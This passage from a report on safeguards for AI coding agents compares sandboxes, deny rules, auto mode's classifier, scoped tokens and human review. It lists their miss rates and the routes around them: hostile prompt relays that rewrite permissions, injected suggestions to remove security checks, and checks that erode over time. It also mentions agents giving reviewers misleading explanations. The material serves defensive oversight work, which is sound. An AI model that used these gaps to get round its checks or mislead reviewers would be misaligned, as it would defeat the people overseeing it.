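Some of those sessions may have been well protected. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends the bypass mode only for isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines, and Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions ran in one. Anthropic published the figures to support making auto mode the default in August, and they predate that change. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, so the share of unchecked commands may have fallen since then.

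These developers mostly turned off repeated prompts rather than a hard limit. Anthropic's sandbox removed most of the prompts, so a hard limit can reduce the pressure to bypass checks if it allows ordinary work. A limit that blocks ordinary work would create the same pressure again.

Answering a prompt can also loosen permissions. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes how an answer to a Claude Code prompt can include an update that adds, removes or replaces rules, or changes the permission mode. Some developers use tools that relay prompts to a phone or a chat, so a faulty or hostile relay could rewrite the policy while answering a single prompt.

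### Reliability as designed and as used

Suppose a rule stops every harmful action of some kind, but developers leave it on in only 75% of sessions. A classifier stops 89% of the same actions, and developers leave it on in 95% of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the classifier stops about 85% of them and the rule stops only 75%, because developers are more willing to leave the classifier on.

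This calculation suits a company choosing a default for many users, but not an administrator who can lock the rule on and check that it stays on, because the rule then stops everything it covers. Both figures are worth reporting, since the designed guarantee describes what happens while its conditions hold, and data on use shows how often they hold. One of those conditions is that the gate is switched on, and someone has to verify it like the others.

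### The example task, safeguard by safeguard

The table applies the classification to the bug fix. It assumes that the developer has removed the cloud credential and the deployment token, given the agent a token for one repository, and set a strict egress allowlist. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be ranked or multiplied.

Steering files have no measured reliability rate. Dhuri meant to compare how agents behave at a forbidden boundary with and without a rules file, but a scripting error left the enforced gate on in both cases at three of the four boundaries.

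| Safeguard | Who or what decides? | Guarantee or measured rate | Conditions | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering file | The agent's model | No reliable rate | The model follows the file | Anything the agent's access allows |
| Training against injection | The agent's model | For Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeed; 5–6% after 100 | Attacks resemble those in the test | The agent follows a stranger's instructions |
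| Auto mode's classifier | A second model | Missed 11% of dangerous commands in one test and 17% of overeager actions in another | The action reaches the classifier; the request states its limits | Missed commands; edits inside the project |
| Deny rule | A fixed rule in the harness | No matching tool call runs | The session loads the rule; no mod overrides it | The same effect through another command or a script |
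| Scoped token, other credentials removed | The services that accept the token | The agent cannot open the stored data or release the product | No other route to the credentials, including through the build pipeline | Harmful branches and pull requests |
| Sandbox | A fixed rule in the kernel | Commands cannot write outside the permitted folders | The sandbox is on; no retries outside it; no kernel flaw | Damage to the project copy |
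| Strict egress allowlist | A fixed rule in the proxy | Commands connect only to GitHub and the package registry | The proxy is the only way out | A leak through either site |
| Required checks before a merge | A fixed rule | No change merges without a pass; scanners missed 18% to 98% of flaws | The agent cannot edit the checks; nobody bypasses them | Flaws that no check describes |
| Review by a different model | Another model | No rate for hostile code; a mixed pair found 57% of planted errors | A fresh conversation; the patch does not redirect the reviewer | Flaws that both models overlook |
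| Approval prompt | The developer | The command waits; testers refused 13.6% of dangerous ones | No earlier approval covers the command | Commands the developer misjudges |
| Review of the pull request | Another developer | The merge waits; no measured catch rate | Nobody can merge without the review | Flaws the reviewer overlooks |
| Approval of the release | The person responsible | The release waits; no measured catch rate | Only the pipeline holds the deployment token | A flaw that reaches customers |

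Each harm needs its own calculation, which should include only the rows for safeguards that cover that harm. The absence of the credential guarantees that the agent can't steal the company's stored data, unless someone has left a copy of the credential where the agent can find it. The classifier is a backstop for that case. Only the checks and the reviewers protect against a flaw in the patch, because the sandbox, the token and the allowlist don't cover that harm.

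#### Harms that no rule covers

Some harms remain because nobody has expressed them as a condition that software can check. The patch may fix the reported bug but also make the export skip unreadable records. The agent may adopt a stranger's suggestion to remove a security check that no test covers. It may misunderstand the request and do the wrong thing without breaking any rule. On a private project, it may put confidential text into a comment it is allowed to post.

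A team can turn some of these into tests, but the rest depend on people and models, and all of them may be reading the same misleading explanation from the agent.

### How safeguards weaken over time

A table like this describes a deployment on one day. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how such a deployment might change. They used public documents from AI developers to model a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. With one of their methods, they found four ways that ordinary variations in people's and machines' work can combine to cause harm even though no part has failed.

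Safeguards can weaken together over time. Permission exceptions accumulate, someone deletes monitoring rules that never found anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision is reasonable, but people make them all under the same pressures, such as alert fatigue and the need to be productive. Safeguards that once failed independently may then let the same problems through. The growth in broad allow rules for Claude Code looks like an early stage of this process.

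A model upgrade can abruptly change an agent's behaviour while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. Upgrading a checker's model can likewise change what the checker catches. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while the newer Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised 4. The testing conditions differed somewhat, but a team that swapped one model for the other would still have a different safeguard under the same name. Such a swap can happen without notice. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older model answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field recorded with each call.

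As the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate in the codebase, they can become the standard against which people and tools judge the agent's next change. If the agent consistently makes a certain mistake, its tests may treat that mistake as correct.

Reviewers can also anchor on the agent's explanation of its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation in the pull request before the code may look for confirmation that the two match. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time.

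Monitoring may come too late to compensate. The public accounts they used describe reviews that take place after agent sessions end, so a warning may arrive after the change has been merged.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed work as companies describe it, which can differ from how people do it. They have no data on whether these patterns occur or how severe they are, and a language model helped suggest candidate patterns. The patterns are best read as hypotheses that a company can test with its own records. It could measure, for example, the share of activity that monitoring covers, the delay between an alert and a response, the number of pull requests per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

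### When to classify a safeguard again

Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A team can apply it by rechecking the table whenever something that a guarantee or rate depends on changes.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model for the agent or a checker | All measured rates, and whether the limits still suit what the agent can do |
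| A new tool, credential, shared folder or allowed domain | The harm that remains, and any new route past a gate |
| A new allow rule, sandbox exception, plug-in or mod | Whether a fixed rule still decides |
| An update to the harness, or a newly disclosed bypass | The conditions of the guarantees it affects |
| More prompts per session or pull requests per reviewer | The quality of human decisions |
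| More frequent use of the bypass mode | Whether the safeguard is on, and why people turn it off |

A small change in settings can move a safeguard from one class to another. If a developer in auto mode makes a strict egress allowlist non-strict, a classifier starts deciding whether to allow connections to unlisted hosts. The proxy and the list don't change, but the safeguard is now probabilistic for those hosts, and the old guarantee no longer applies.

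Software can detect some of these changes. Microsoft suggests that security teams search for agents that act without asking for approval and whose accounts can reach live systems, code repositories or build pipelines, then turn the search into an automatic alert. Other changes, such as a reviewer's declining attention, require regular sampling.

When a check finds that the agent has outgrown its safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues propose that the company either upgrade them or restrict the agent to what they can cover. Someone needs the authority to impose that restriction. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an agent's deployment, but none that could reduce it.
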